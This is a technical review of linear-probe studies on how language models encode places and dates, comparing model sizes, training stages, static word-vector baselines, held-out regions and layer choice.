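Scores that Godey and colleagues published for smaller Pythia models allow a rough estimate of the gap between Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B. Pythia-2.8B left 0.250 of the variance in world places unexplained. Extending the Pythia trend gives about 0.20 to 0.21 for Pythia-6.9B, compared with the 0.119 measured for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B therefore leaves about 40% less variance unexplained, although the two models have the same width and depth and almost the same number of parameters. By comparison, the tenfold increase in size from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B reduces unexplained variance by 25%. The estimate combines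 two studies that used different prompts and chose layers differently, so only its approximate size is meaningful.

This pair shows that training can change fidelity a great deal even when the network's shape stays the same. It doesn't show that the number of tokens is the reason, because Meta sampled factual sources more heavily for Llama-2 and the two models tokenize text differently. Their layers also differ. As Viswanathan and colleagues describe, Pythia adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, while Llama-3, like Llama-2, adds the attention output first.

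Viswanathan and colleagues list three more models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, namely Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and OPT-6.7B. Probing all five on the same places would better show how much fidelity varies between training recipes. Pythia's published snapshots could be used to test the token explanation more cleanly, because only the amount of training differs between them.

The pair also can't show that width is unimportant. Pythia models of every size were trained on the same text, so differences in data can explain the gap between families but not the rise in accuracy with size within Pythia.

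Comparing Pythia-1B with Pythia-1.4B comes closer to isolating size, because the two models have the same width and training corpus but different depths. If longer vectors alone caused better scores, the two models should score alike. If parameter count mattered as the Pythia trend suggests, R² on world places should be about 0.02 higher for the larger model. A single run could easily miss that difference, which is only twice the gap between Barenholtz's repeat measurements and Gurnee and Tegmark's originals. For bindings, the difference seems to be small, since the accuracy of Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes barely changed from Pythia-1B to Pythia-6.9B.

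### Varying the number of labels and the size of the model

A probe with more coefficients normally needs more labelled examples, so a study that varies both the model and the number of labels can test whether larger models get better scores because their probes are bigger. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ran such a study on 20 base models from five families, with 32 to 1,000,000 labels per model.

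For one task, they took facts about the world from a database derived from Wikidata and wrote each one as a short sentence, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". They then made a false version of each sentence by substituting an answer that is true of someone else, here the Marine Corps. The probe has to distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. The facts cover 37 relations, including birthplaces, spouses and political parties, and each relation is entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The probe therefore can't succeed by learning which answers are common for a particular relation.

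Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false sentence a higher "false" score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an error of 0. They use two probes. The first is a linear classifier on a single layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The second, adapted from a production safety monitor, reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score.

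With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe on the Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Across the seven sizes it follows a power law,

E(N) = A · N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22

where *N* is the parameter count in billions. Doubling the model multiplies the error by 0.86, and halving the error takes a model more than 20 times as large. No model lies more than 0.012 from the line. The exponent differs between families, from 0.10 for Ministral-3 to 0.41 for Qwen3.5.

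An exponent fitted to a few neighbouring model sizes is unreliable. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of adjacent Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. When they used four adjacent sizes, which span a factor of about ten or more in parameters, α stayed between 0.17 and 0.25. The exponents for places and dates in Llama-2 were fitted to only two models each, so they are probably less reliable than the four-model fits.

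#### Larger models need fewer labels

As labels accumulate, the error falls from 0.5 towards the floor *E(N)*. Wu and Wei describe the fall with

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · D₀ / (D + D₀)

where *D* is the number of labels. When *D* equals *D₀*, the fraction is one half, so *D₀* is the number of labels that brings the probe halfway from guessing to its floor. For the all-layer probe it was about 8,200 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 for the largest. The larger model is also at a lower error when it gets there, about 0.28 compared with 0.34.

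| Qwen2.5 model | Width (weights in the one-layer probe) | Layers | Weights in the all-layer probe | Halfway labels, one-layer probe | Halfway labels, all-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 21,504 | 1,788 | 8,177 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 43,008 | 395 | 2,036 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 73,728 | 127 | 975 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 100,352 | 99 | 2,132 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 245,760 | 65 | 846 |
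| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 327,680 | 63 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 655,360 | 15 | 243 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the all-layer probe gains 30 times as many weights but needs only 1/34 as many labels. The one-layer probe gains nine times as many weights and needs less than a hundredth as many labels, though its value of 15 labels is extrapolated below the smallest number tested. Larger models need fewer labels because their hidden states separate true and false sentences more clearly, and a regularised probe can find a prominent direction from a few dozen examples even when it has thousands of weights. If greater width only gave the regression more coefficients to fit, the probes should have needed more labels as width increased.

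The decline isn't smooth. The all-layer probe needs more than twice as many labels for the 7B model as for the 3B model, and more for the 32B model than for the 14B model. Across the seven sizes, Wu and Wei approximate the trend as *D₀* = 3,400/√*N*.

#### Why width is still in the picture

Probes need fewer labels as models grow, which is evidence against the idea that they work better on larger models because they have more coefficients. This finding is still consistent with wider hidden states storing facts more cleanly, because cleaner storage would also make the truth direction easier to find.

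Wu and Wei's fits can't separate width from what the model has learned. The width of Qwen2.5 models grows roughly as *N* to the power 0.44, so a law in parameter count is nearly a law in width. When they replaced √*N* with the width in the label formula, the typical error of the fit changed from 0.023 to 0.024, and the number of labels needed was almost inversely proportional to width. They also predicted the truth probe's error floor for a model left out of the fit, across all five families. The typical miss was about 17% of the error using width, 21% using parameter count and 29% using the number of layers. Width predicted best, though the differences are small for 20 models.

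Qwen2.5-14B and 32B both have a hidden-state width of 5,120. The one-layer probe needs 65 labels on the 14B model and 63 on the 32B model, as expected if width determines how many labels are needed. The all-layer probe reaches an error of 0.20 with fewer labels on the 14B model (2,100 against 4,700), but reaches 0.10 with fewer labels on the 32B model (9,900 against 17,000). One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that extra layers and weights can lower the error floor without making the probe learn faster.

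The choice of probe also affects how fast the error appears to fall with size. On Qwen2.5, α is 0.22 for the all-layer probe and 0.28 for the one-layer probe. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC is 0.08 higher than the one-layer probe's on the smallest model, but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. Small models spread usable information over layers and tokens that the one-layer probe doesn't use, so it understates how well facts can be read from them. But adding a hidden layer of 16, 64 or 256 units to the one-layer probe changed AUROC by less than 0.005 on average over 13 models.

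#### The same width at different stages of training

Wu and Wei also probed unfinished versions of OLMo-3. A model has the same width, depth and parameter count throughout training, so any change in the probe's error comes from changes in the weights. For the 7B model, the one-layer probe's error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the released model. For the 32B model, it was 0.177 after 15,000 steps, 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 in the released model.

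Training therefore cut the 7B model's error by a factor of 2.6, while the finished 32B model's error was lower than the finished 7B model's by a factor of 1.5. This is the clearest evidence here that a probe's score depends heavily on what the model has learned and not only on the shape of the network, and it makes Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation of the gap between Llama and Pythia more plausible. Fine-tuning after pretraining lowered the error further, to 0.096 at 7B and 0.062 at 32B. At every size in the Qwen2.5 family, the instruction-tuned model's error was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base model's, with 100,000 labels.

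In the truth task, spelling partly reveals the answer for two of the test relations, a person's given name and membership of a class. A classifier given one sentence at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on class membership. Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test set, so some of the larger models' advantage might come from reading these cues more reliably. The OLMo-3 results don't rule this out, because a model can also learn to use spelling during training.

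### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word one random label and uses the same words in training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task. Belinkov notes that ranking two sets of hidden states by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. This is a reason to check selectivity when comparing model sizes, because the wider probe has more room to memorise.

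The standard control task is almost useless for places because each name appears only once. Nothing a probe memorises about the training places helps it predict random coordinates for new ones, so the control score will be near zero at every width. A more demanding control would give the same random coordinates to all names that share a piece, such as the same final token, and test whether a wider hidden state makes those assignments easier to learn. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to design control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

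Among the comparisons across model sizes, Liétard and colleagues' city probes and the later version of Bortoletto and colleagues' belief study include controls of this kind. Wu and Wei ran no such controls and instead rely on paired sentences, which share every word except the answer, to keep a probe from succeeding on wording alone.

### Description length

Voita and Titov's description-length method measures how many bits someone would need to send the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender trains a probe on a first block of labels, uses its predictions to compress the next block, then retrains on both and repeats the process with later blocks. If the probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions mean fewer bits.

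Without a probe, encoding 1,000 true-or-false labels takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe on one model needs 100 labels to learn to give the right answer a probability of 0.9, and a probe on another model needs 500. The first code takes 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits, and the second takes 500 + 500 × 0.152, or 576 bits. Both probes become equally accurate, but the answer is much easier to extract from the first model's hidden states. The labels a wide probe uses while learning to ignore irrelevant entries also add to the code length.

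Description length would combine the two trends that Wu and Wei found into a single number, because a lower error floor and a faster fall in error both shorten the code. They point out this connection but did not compute code lengths. Their label curves suggest that the codes would get shorter as models grow, even though the probes have more weights.

### Untrained networks

Li and colleagues compared their state probes with probes on a network with random weights, but neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Godey and colleagues report such a baseline for their size comparisons.

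The baseline would be especially informative for small models, because an untrained network's score can rise with width. Before training, each token has a random vector, and the hidden state of a name's last token is largely a scrambled version of that vector. Suppose the names in the world dataset end in 5,000 different, equally common tokens, and the last token explains 30% of the variance in latitude. Ignoring estimation error, a linear regression on random vectors of width *d* can capture on average *d*/5,000 of that 30%. R² would then be about 0.05 at Pythia-160M's width of 768 and about 0.15 at Pythia-2.8B's width of 2,560.

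In this invented case, width alone would add 0.10 to R² without any training, half of the 0.20 by which Pythia-2.8B outscored Pythia-160M on world places. The effect may be quite different for real names. Trained models don't keep random token vectors, and a large model could encode the locations of the same places whether or not the last token of each name indicated them. Fitting the same ridge regression to a randomly initialised copy of each Pythia model would measure how much width adds without training, and only the probes would need to be trained.

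## Comparison with word vectors and tests on unseen regions and periods

A larger model could score better on places because its hidden states encode the positions of towns relative to each other more accurately. It could also score better only because they more often encode the right country for a town, such as Belgium for Ghent, and the probe could then supply the country's approximate location.

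Gurnee and Tegmark raised the second possibility themselves, with their example of a probe that learns each country's coordinates from its training labels while the model supplies only country membership. Barenholtz simulated a perfect version of this probe by giving every test place the average coordinates of the training places in its true country. R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-70B's 0.911. Country knowledge alone could therefore produce the entire rise in R² with model size. If a model knows the country for some share of places and the probe guesses the world average for the rest, that share only has to grow from about 91% to about 94% to raise R² from the 7B model's 0.881 to the 70B model's 0.911.

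Models get countries wrong often enough for this to matter. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct which country each of Gurnee and Tegmark's roughly 40,000 places was in, and it answered incorrectly for about 7,000. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) gives some direct evidence of country features. It applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list, to Gemma-2-9B. Some of the features it catalogued belong to a single country, and others are among the most active for three or more countries. It searched for cultural features, and only in one model, so it can't show how country features change with model size.

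### Leaving out whole countries, states and decades

Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by holding out blocks of data when training the probe. Depending on the dataset, a block was a country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year. In each cell below, the first number is the average proximity error when the probe's training data included the block, and the second is the error when it did not.

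| Dataset (block left out) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World (country) | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.068 → 0.156 | 0.071 → 0.164 |
| USA (state) | 0.144 → 0.192 | 0.144 → 0.189 | 0.121 → 0.188 |
| New York City (borough) | 0.331 → 0.473 | 0.319 → 0.470 | 0.262 → 0.433 |
| Historical figures (century) | 0.129 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.126 | 0.115 → 0.119 |
| Entertainment (decade) | 0.147 → 0.158 | 0.141 → 0.152 | 0.105 → 0.122 |
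| Headlines (year) | 0.258 → 0.264 | 0.223 → 0.235 | 0.182 → 0.200 |

Larger models are barely more accurate on unseen countries or states. The US results show this most clearly, with the 70B model's error 16% lower than the 7B model's on familiar states but only 2% lower on unseen ones. Size helps more with unseen dates. From 7B to 70B, the error falls by 23% for unseen decades of entertainment and 24% for unseen years of headlines, nearly as much as for familiar decades and years.

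All these errors are below 0.5, the score for random predictions, but that is a lenient standard. A probe that puts every unseen item in the middle would have an average proximity error of 0.375 for dates spread evenly over a period, and about 0.29 for places spread evenly over a disc. Real places aren't spread so evenly, but by this rough standard the probes learned something that applies to unseen countries and states, and probably nothing that applies to unseen boroughs.

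Gurnee and Tegmark found that predictions for an unseen country usually lay in the right direction from the centre of the data, but not at the right position. This counts against the simplest version of the country hypothesis, because with only one direction per country, a probe would give every place in an unseen country the same default position. Gurnee and Tegmark took the result as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises the conversion to degrees. They conceded that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that ignores national borders could produce the same result. Features for "southern Europe" or "Spanish-speaking" would place an unseen country in roughly the right area, and the features that several countries share in Gemma-2-9B might work this way.

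On familiar countries, proximity error stays flat while R² rises, which can happen if the larger model mainly corrects gross mistakes. For example, if 980 of 1,000 places are off by 800 km and the other 20 are on the wrong continent, off by 8,000 km, those 20 account for two thirds of the total squared error. If a larger model corrects ten of them, the squared error falls by a third and R² rises noticeably. But even if the proximity error of those ten drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the average over all 1,000 places changes by less than 0.005. Placing a town on the wrong continent usually means mistaking its country, so better sorting of places by country explains this pattern at least as well as a finer map does.

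### Leaving out whole kinds of entity

A probe could also combine one direction for the latitude of cities with another for the latitude of lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any entities of one kind, such as books, and then tested it on those. They did this only for kinds that don't make up most of a dataset, so the first number in each cell differs from the one in the previous table.

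| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.120 → 0.151 | 0.117 → 0.147 | 0.113 → 0.147 |
| USA | 0.206 → 0.262 | 0.197 → 0.259 | 0.173 → 0.203 |
| New York City | 0.313 → 0.367 | 0.310 → 0.377 | 0.266 → 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.164 → 0.168 | 0.153 → 0.159 | 0.149 → 0.149 |
| Entertainment | 0.224 → 0.305 | 0.207 → 0.283 | 0.159 → 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.199 → 0.289 | 0.171 → 0.266 | 0.144 → 0.219 |

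The probes mostly work on new kinds of entity. Entertainment is the main exception, though they still predict the order of release dates accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark think the predictions are shifted as a whole, because songs, films and books are distributed differently over time.

For the US data, the error on an unseen type of place falls from 0.262 to 0.203 with the larger model, while the error on an unseen state hardly changes. The larger model is better at relating an unfamiliar type of place to states the probe was trained on, as one would expect if its main advantage is identifying more reliably which state a place is in.

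### Geography in word statistics

Text can yield a rough map without a language model. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) mapped 50 large US cities using articles from three newspapers. They counted which words appeared in which paragraphs, compressed the counts into a 300-number vector for each word, and measured the similarity between each pair of cities' vectors. A standard scaling method then arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. This arrangement's correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) recovered the layout of Middle Earth's cities from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

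These maps were relative. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the linguistic data didn't distinguish north from south or east from west. Supervised probes don't have this limit because their labels define the axes.

Researchers have disagreed about which word statistics are needed to recover a map. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional word-vector methods need direct co-occurrences of city names, but Karkada and colleagues found that months still formed a circle after the direct co-occurrences of month names were removed.

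Early language models did worse than Word2Vec word vectors in the experiments of Liétard and colleagues. A small neural-network probe trained to predict city coordinates cut the error by 67% relative to shuffled labels with Word2Vec, and by at most 59% with any of the language models. Word2Vec also separated countries most clearly. The average similarity between two cities' vectors was 0.51 for cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries, a gap of 0.27. The gap was 0.12 for the larger BERT and 0.06 for the smaller. For RoBERTa, it shrank with model size, from 0.03 to 0.01.

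### Static vectors on the same places and people

Barenholtz ran the comparison with word vectors that Gurnee and Tegmark had left out. He took their world places and historical figures, with the same training and test names, and represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors, so no network processed the name and word order played no role. He used three published sets of 300-dimensional vectors.

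| Representation | R², places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Word2Vec | 0.560 | 0.421 |
| fastText | 0.590 | 0.574 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.785 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.835 |

The static scores cover only names with at least one known word, which is 85–92% of places and 97–98% of figures. To see what the probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were closest to those of eastern, western, northern or southern places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue" and "mozambican". None of these words gives a coordinate, but together they are strong clues to the part of the world a name comes from.

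The language models clearly do better than the static word vectors, and their larger number of inputs doesn't explain the difference. Barenholtz reduced the hidden states to 300 principal components, the same number of inputs as the static vectors.

| Model | Latitude, all entries | Latitude, 300 components | Longitude, all entries | Longitude, 300 components | Year of death, all entries | Year of death, 300 components |
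|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

No score fell by more than 0.03, and the gap between the two models stayed about the same. Keeping a fixed number of components can penalise a larger model unfairly, but that evidently didn't happen here. The test covers only two models, from different families, so it is better evidence of how transformers compare with word vectors than of the effect of size.

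Averaging the input vectors of all of a name's tokens, before any layer has processed them, gave R² between 0.52 and 0.60, about the same as the static vectors. Combining the tokens therefore doesn't explain the hidden states' advantage either, and most of it must come from what the layers compute.

### Vectors for the right place or person

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish between places that share a name, such as cities named Springfield. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The comparison below uses only the test items that have such a vector, and these items are easier for every method.

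| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

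By R², the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death, but they fall 0.11 short of Llama-2-7B on places. Their median error on places is twice that of Pythia-2.8B, despite the equal R². Pythia must therefore be close most of the time and occasionally far off, while the article vectors are moderately off nearly everywhere. R² alone does not show this difference, which matters for a map because one would want typical precision.

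Barenholtz says the article vectors also have an unfair advantage. Each one already represents a specific place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name, and the vectors are trained on the encyclopedia that supplied the list of places. He presents them as proof that fixed word associations can be enough, not as a fair comparison with language models.

### Sorting into groups and ordering within them

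Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. He found that every representation orders items poorly within those groups, which he tested by subtracting each group's average from the predictions and the true values and then correlating what was left.

| Representation | Latitude within continents | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year within centuries |
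|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| True country's average | 0.92 | – | – | – |

For the historical figures, knowing only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later is enough for an R² of 0.80, about what Llama-2-7B achieves.

These numbers support his reading less firmly than they seem to. Differences between countries make up about 96% of the variance in the coordinates, so any large gain in R² must come from better separation between countries, whatever the model represents. An imprecise map would also produce low correlations within countries. If places are spread evenly over a country that is 600 km from north to south, and a probe with no information about countries makes random errors with a standard deviation of 700 km, the correlation within the country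 would be about 0.24, in the range of the two language models. The problem is worse within centuries, because the median error is near 100 years, the length of the whole group.

In a more informative test, Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected, but the new probe ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia-2.8B. The original probe probably made little use of this information because separating countries reduces the squared error much more than ordering places within them.

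Next he removed whatever the remainder shared with the static word vectors. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 in Llama-2-7B, and to 0.37 and 0.34 in Pythia-2.8B. Removing random directions with the same variance barely changed them. Both models therefore contain some ordering within countries that averaged word vectors don't account for. For people, by contrast, almost no such ordering within centuries remained in Llama-2-7B, where the correlation was only 0.13 before this step and fell to 0.03.

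### Unseen continents and long periods

Barenholtz also left out larger blocks than Gurnee and Tegmark had, removing each of five continents in turn. Every representation did worse than guessing the average. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For GloVe, it was −0.52 and −0.89. When the Americas were missing from the training data, the median longitude error there was more than 140 degrees for all four representations in his breakdown by continent.

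If a model represented longitude along one straight direction, a probe fitted to the other continents should predict longitudes in the Americas reasonably well. Its failure there is evidence against such a direction in these models, but the evidence is limited because longitude jumps at the 180th meridian. Fiji (178° E) and Samoa (172° W) are ten degrees apart on the globe but 350 apart as numbers. The globe probes in jacob_drori's post avoid the jump by predicting three-dimensional coordinates, and their average error, measured straight through the Earth, was 535 miles. That figure comes from a random split and excludes places whose country the model got wrong, so it doesn't show whether a globe probe would work on an unseen continent.

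Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five equal-sized blocks by year of death and tested the probe on a block left out of training. For the three middle blocks, median errors stayed close to those under a random split. They were 97 to 133 years for Llama-2-7B, compared with 101 under the random split, and 156 to 183 years for GloVe, compared with 174. Both did much worse on the earliest block (deaths up to 1150) and the latest (deaths after 1814), where the probe had to extrapolate beyond its training dates. Llama-2-7B's median errors there were 509 and 337 years, respectively.

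Static vectors can therefore also predict dates within a gap in the training data. This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's good results for unseen centuries, decades and years as evidence of a timeline, because most of those periods had training data on both sides. Feuerstein and colleagues found the same limit in commercial embedding models, which put news days in order between their reference dates but not reliably beyond them.

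In another respect, their method is evidence that the vectors contain a map. They used two pairs of places as the ends of an axis and, without fitting a regression, ranked other well-known places by their position along it. The ranking correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. Four places are too few to fit a probe that locates every country, so the layout must already have been in the vectors.

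All these tests withhold regions from the probe, but the language model was trained on text about them. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld regions from the model's fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models of 9 to 20 billion parameters on Airbnb listings to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, then asked for descriptions of areas that the training listings didn't cover. Written coordinates worked best for locations seen in training, but a continuous numerical encoding did better in the withheld areas. Before fine-tuning, two of the three models described locations less accurately than descriptions picked at random. Chu and colleagues didn't compare sizes within a model family, but their test could be used to do so.

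### What a cheap baseline can show

People who think language models contain a map of the world can reasonably argue that finding the same information in static word vectors doesn't make it less of a map. A language model learns only from text, so any map it has must come from the statistics of text, which word vectors summarize more simply. In a comment on jacob_drori's post, gwern noted that finding this information in word vectors could be taken to mean either that language models do nothing special or that word vectors already contain a small model of the world. Grouping places coarsely doesn't rule out a map either. Louwerse and Zwaan recount that people misjudge whether Reno is west of San Diego, apparently because they place cities by state. Nobody concludes from this that people have no mental map.

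Barenholtz accepts most of this. He claims that accurate decoding on held-out names can't distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack such a model. I think his claim holds, because his static word vectors passed the same tests.

*Position* (2024) makes a more aggressive but weaker critique. It produced a map from an untrained network using part of Gurnee and Tegmark's place data, but the network's inputs were apparently the columns of the data table, which include the coordinates. A linear probe can often recover a random network's inputs, so this result is little evidence about a model that receives only names.

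### The part of the gain that survives

Averaged static word vectors, with 300 fixed numbers per word, do about as well on places as Pythia-160M did in Godey and colleagues' probes, where R² was 0.553. So as Pythia models grow to about 160 million parameters, their accuracy only rises to that of the averaged vectors. Pythia-2.8B is much more accurate than the averaged vectors but only about as accurate as the article vectors.

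Every Llama-2 model scores far above the averaged word vectors, so those vectors can't explain the rise from 7B to 70B, but better knowledge of countries can. The rise on world places is within the range that country membership can account for, the typical proximity error doesn't improve, and larger models have almost no advantage on unseen countries and states. The measurements so far are good evidence that larger models sort place names by country more reliably, but there is little evidence that they hold a map that extends further into unseen regions.

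The gain for dates is more robust. Proximity error on unseen decades and years falls by nearly a quarter from 7B to 70B, so the larger model's advantage doesn't come only from labels the probe has memorised. Barenholtz didn't test static vectors on entertainment or headlines, and they might also do well on unseen decades and years, but their score would be the same for both sizes of Llama-2 and so couldn't explain the difference between them.

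It is unclear whether larger models are better at ordering places within a country. Llama-2-7B is better at this than Pythia-2.8B, but the two models differ in training as well as size, and Barenholtz tested no larger models. Applying his country-removal test to Llama-2-13B and 70B would largely answer the question, and the place data and his code are public.

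## Which layers hold these representations in small and large models

Researchers took most of the scores for places and dates from a single layer of each model, either one at a fixed relative depth or the one that scored best. If small and large models encoded a fact at different depths, the choice of layer alone could raise the scores of one size relative to the other.

### The rise and the plateau

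In all nine models that Gurnee and Tegmark tested, R² rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The rise takes about six of the 12 layers in Pythia-160M and about 40 of the 80 in Llama-2-70B.

The published Llama-2 scores come from 60% depth, which is about layer 19 in the 7B model, layer 24 in the 13B and layer 48 in the 70B. In all three models, accuracy stops rising just before this depth, so the scores compare the models at similar points on their accuracy curves.

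Gurnee and Tegmark connect the rise to earlier work on how language models recall facts, which found that feed-forward steps in the early and middle layers add information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name. In "Lake Titicaca", for example, the hidden state of the last token contains nothing about the word "Lake" before the first layer runs. Attention has to bring in the earlier tokens before a feed-forward step can respond to the whole name and add that the lake is in the Andes. Gurnee and Tegmark expect the same or similar components to build the representations of places and dates, though they didn't test this. Their capital-letters result fits the idea, since unusual capitals probably disrupt the early step that joins tokens into a name.

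To measure how much the probe can read before this process starts, Barenholtz also probed layer 0, where the hidden state is just the stored vector of the name's last token. Gurnee and Tegmark began at layer 1. The table gives R² at layer 0, layer 19, and the layer Barenholtz picked using validation data (layer 24, except for year of death in Pythia-2.8B, where it was layer 28).

| Model | Target | Layer 0 | Layer 19 | Validated layer |
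|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Latitude | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Longitude | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Year of death | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | Latitude | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | Longitude | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | Year of death | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The layer-19 scores use different random splits of the same names, so differences of 0.01 in the table mean little. Even so, both models have reached their plateau by layer 19 of 32, since another five or nine layers add at most 0.02.

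The two models score almost the same at layer 0, although Llama-2-7B's vectors have 1,536 more entries. Extra width alone therefore doesn't seem to improve the probe. The gap between the models appears only in later layers, which add 0.26 to the R² for latitude in Pythia-2.8B and 0.39 in Llama-2-7B. This compares only two models, which have different tokenizers, but it suggests that the better model's advantage comes from its layers rather than its stored token vectors.

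Early layers seem to do more processing for people than for places. For places, the last token alone predicts coordinates nearly as well as the average over all of a name's tokens (0.50 against 0.52 for latitude in Pythia-2.8B). For year of death, the average scores 0.52 in both models and the last token only 0.31 to 0.34. The end of a place name, such as "-shire" or "-grad", is often a clue to location by itself, while the end of a surname is a weaker clue to the century.

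The plateau was also measured at one particular token. When Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop to each headline and probed that instead of the last word, their scores improved notably. They suggest that models store a summary of the sentence at the full stop.

### Disagreement over the best layer

Godey and colleagues report that the last layer is generally best for places. Barenholtz saved ten layers, including the last, but layer 24 or 28 performed best on his validation data in both models.

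The two results have nearly the same scores (0.750 and 0.74 on Pythia-2.8B), although they seem to differ on where a model stores geography. When scores plateau across layers, a difference of a few thousandths decides which layer counts as best.

Chance can't be the whole explanation, though. If the last 16 layers of a 32-layer model were exactly tied and noise decided the order, the last layer would score highest about one time in 16. For it to score highest "generally", across many models, the curve must keep rising to the end in their set-up, but the rise could be tiny. With about 7,900 test places and an R² of 0.75, the standard error of R² is roughly 0.005, and much of that error is common to all layers because they are scored on the same places. A true advantage of 0.01 would therefore make the last layer score highest nearly every time.

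The prompt could explain an advantage of that size. Godey and colleagues put "Where is" before each name, while Barenholtz used the bare name. The last layers of a model prepare its prediction of the next word, and location is more relevant to what follows "Where is Ghent" than to what follows "Ghent". Gurnee and Tegmark's prompt tests rule out a large effect, but not one as small as 0.01.

The rules for picking a layer also differed. Barenholtz saved hidden states from only every fourth layer, plus layer 19, so the peak he reports at layer 24 could be anywhere from layer 21 to layer 27. Godey and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. Probing every layer of Pythia-2.8B with both prompts, and choosing the layer by its results on a validation set of places, would resolve most of this uncertainty and take little compute.

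The disagreement has little effect on comparisons of model size. On places, the choice of rule changes the score by 0.01 or 0.02, while going from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B raises it by 0.20.

### An older test that points to the top layers

In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that the lower layers of Llama-2 have almost no factual knowledge and that the top layers hold most of it, with the last layer the best for facts. They found this in both the 7B and the 70B model.

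They didn't train a probe, although their title uses the word "probing". They counted a multiple-choice question as correct if the model gave the right answer the highest log-probability. Scoring an intermediate layer this way requires converting its hidden state into word probabilities as if it were the model's final one. A middle layer can fail this test even if it holds the fact, because the fact may be in a form that the model's output step can't use yet. A linear probe avoids this problem because it learns how to read each layer separately.

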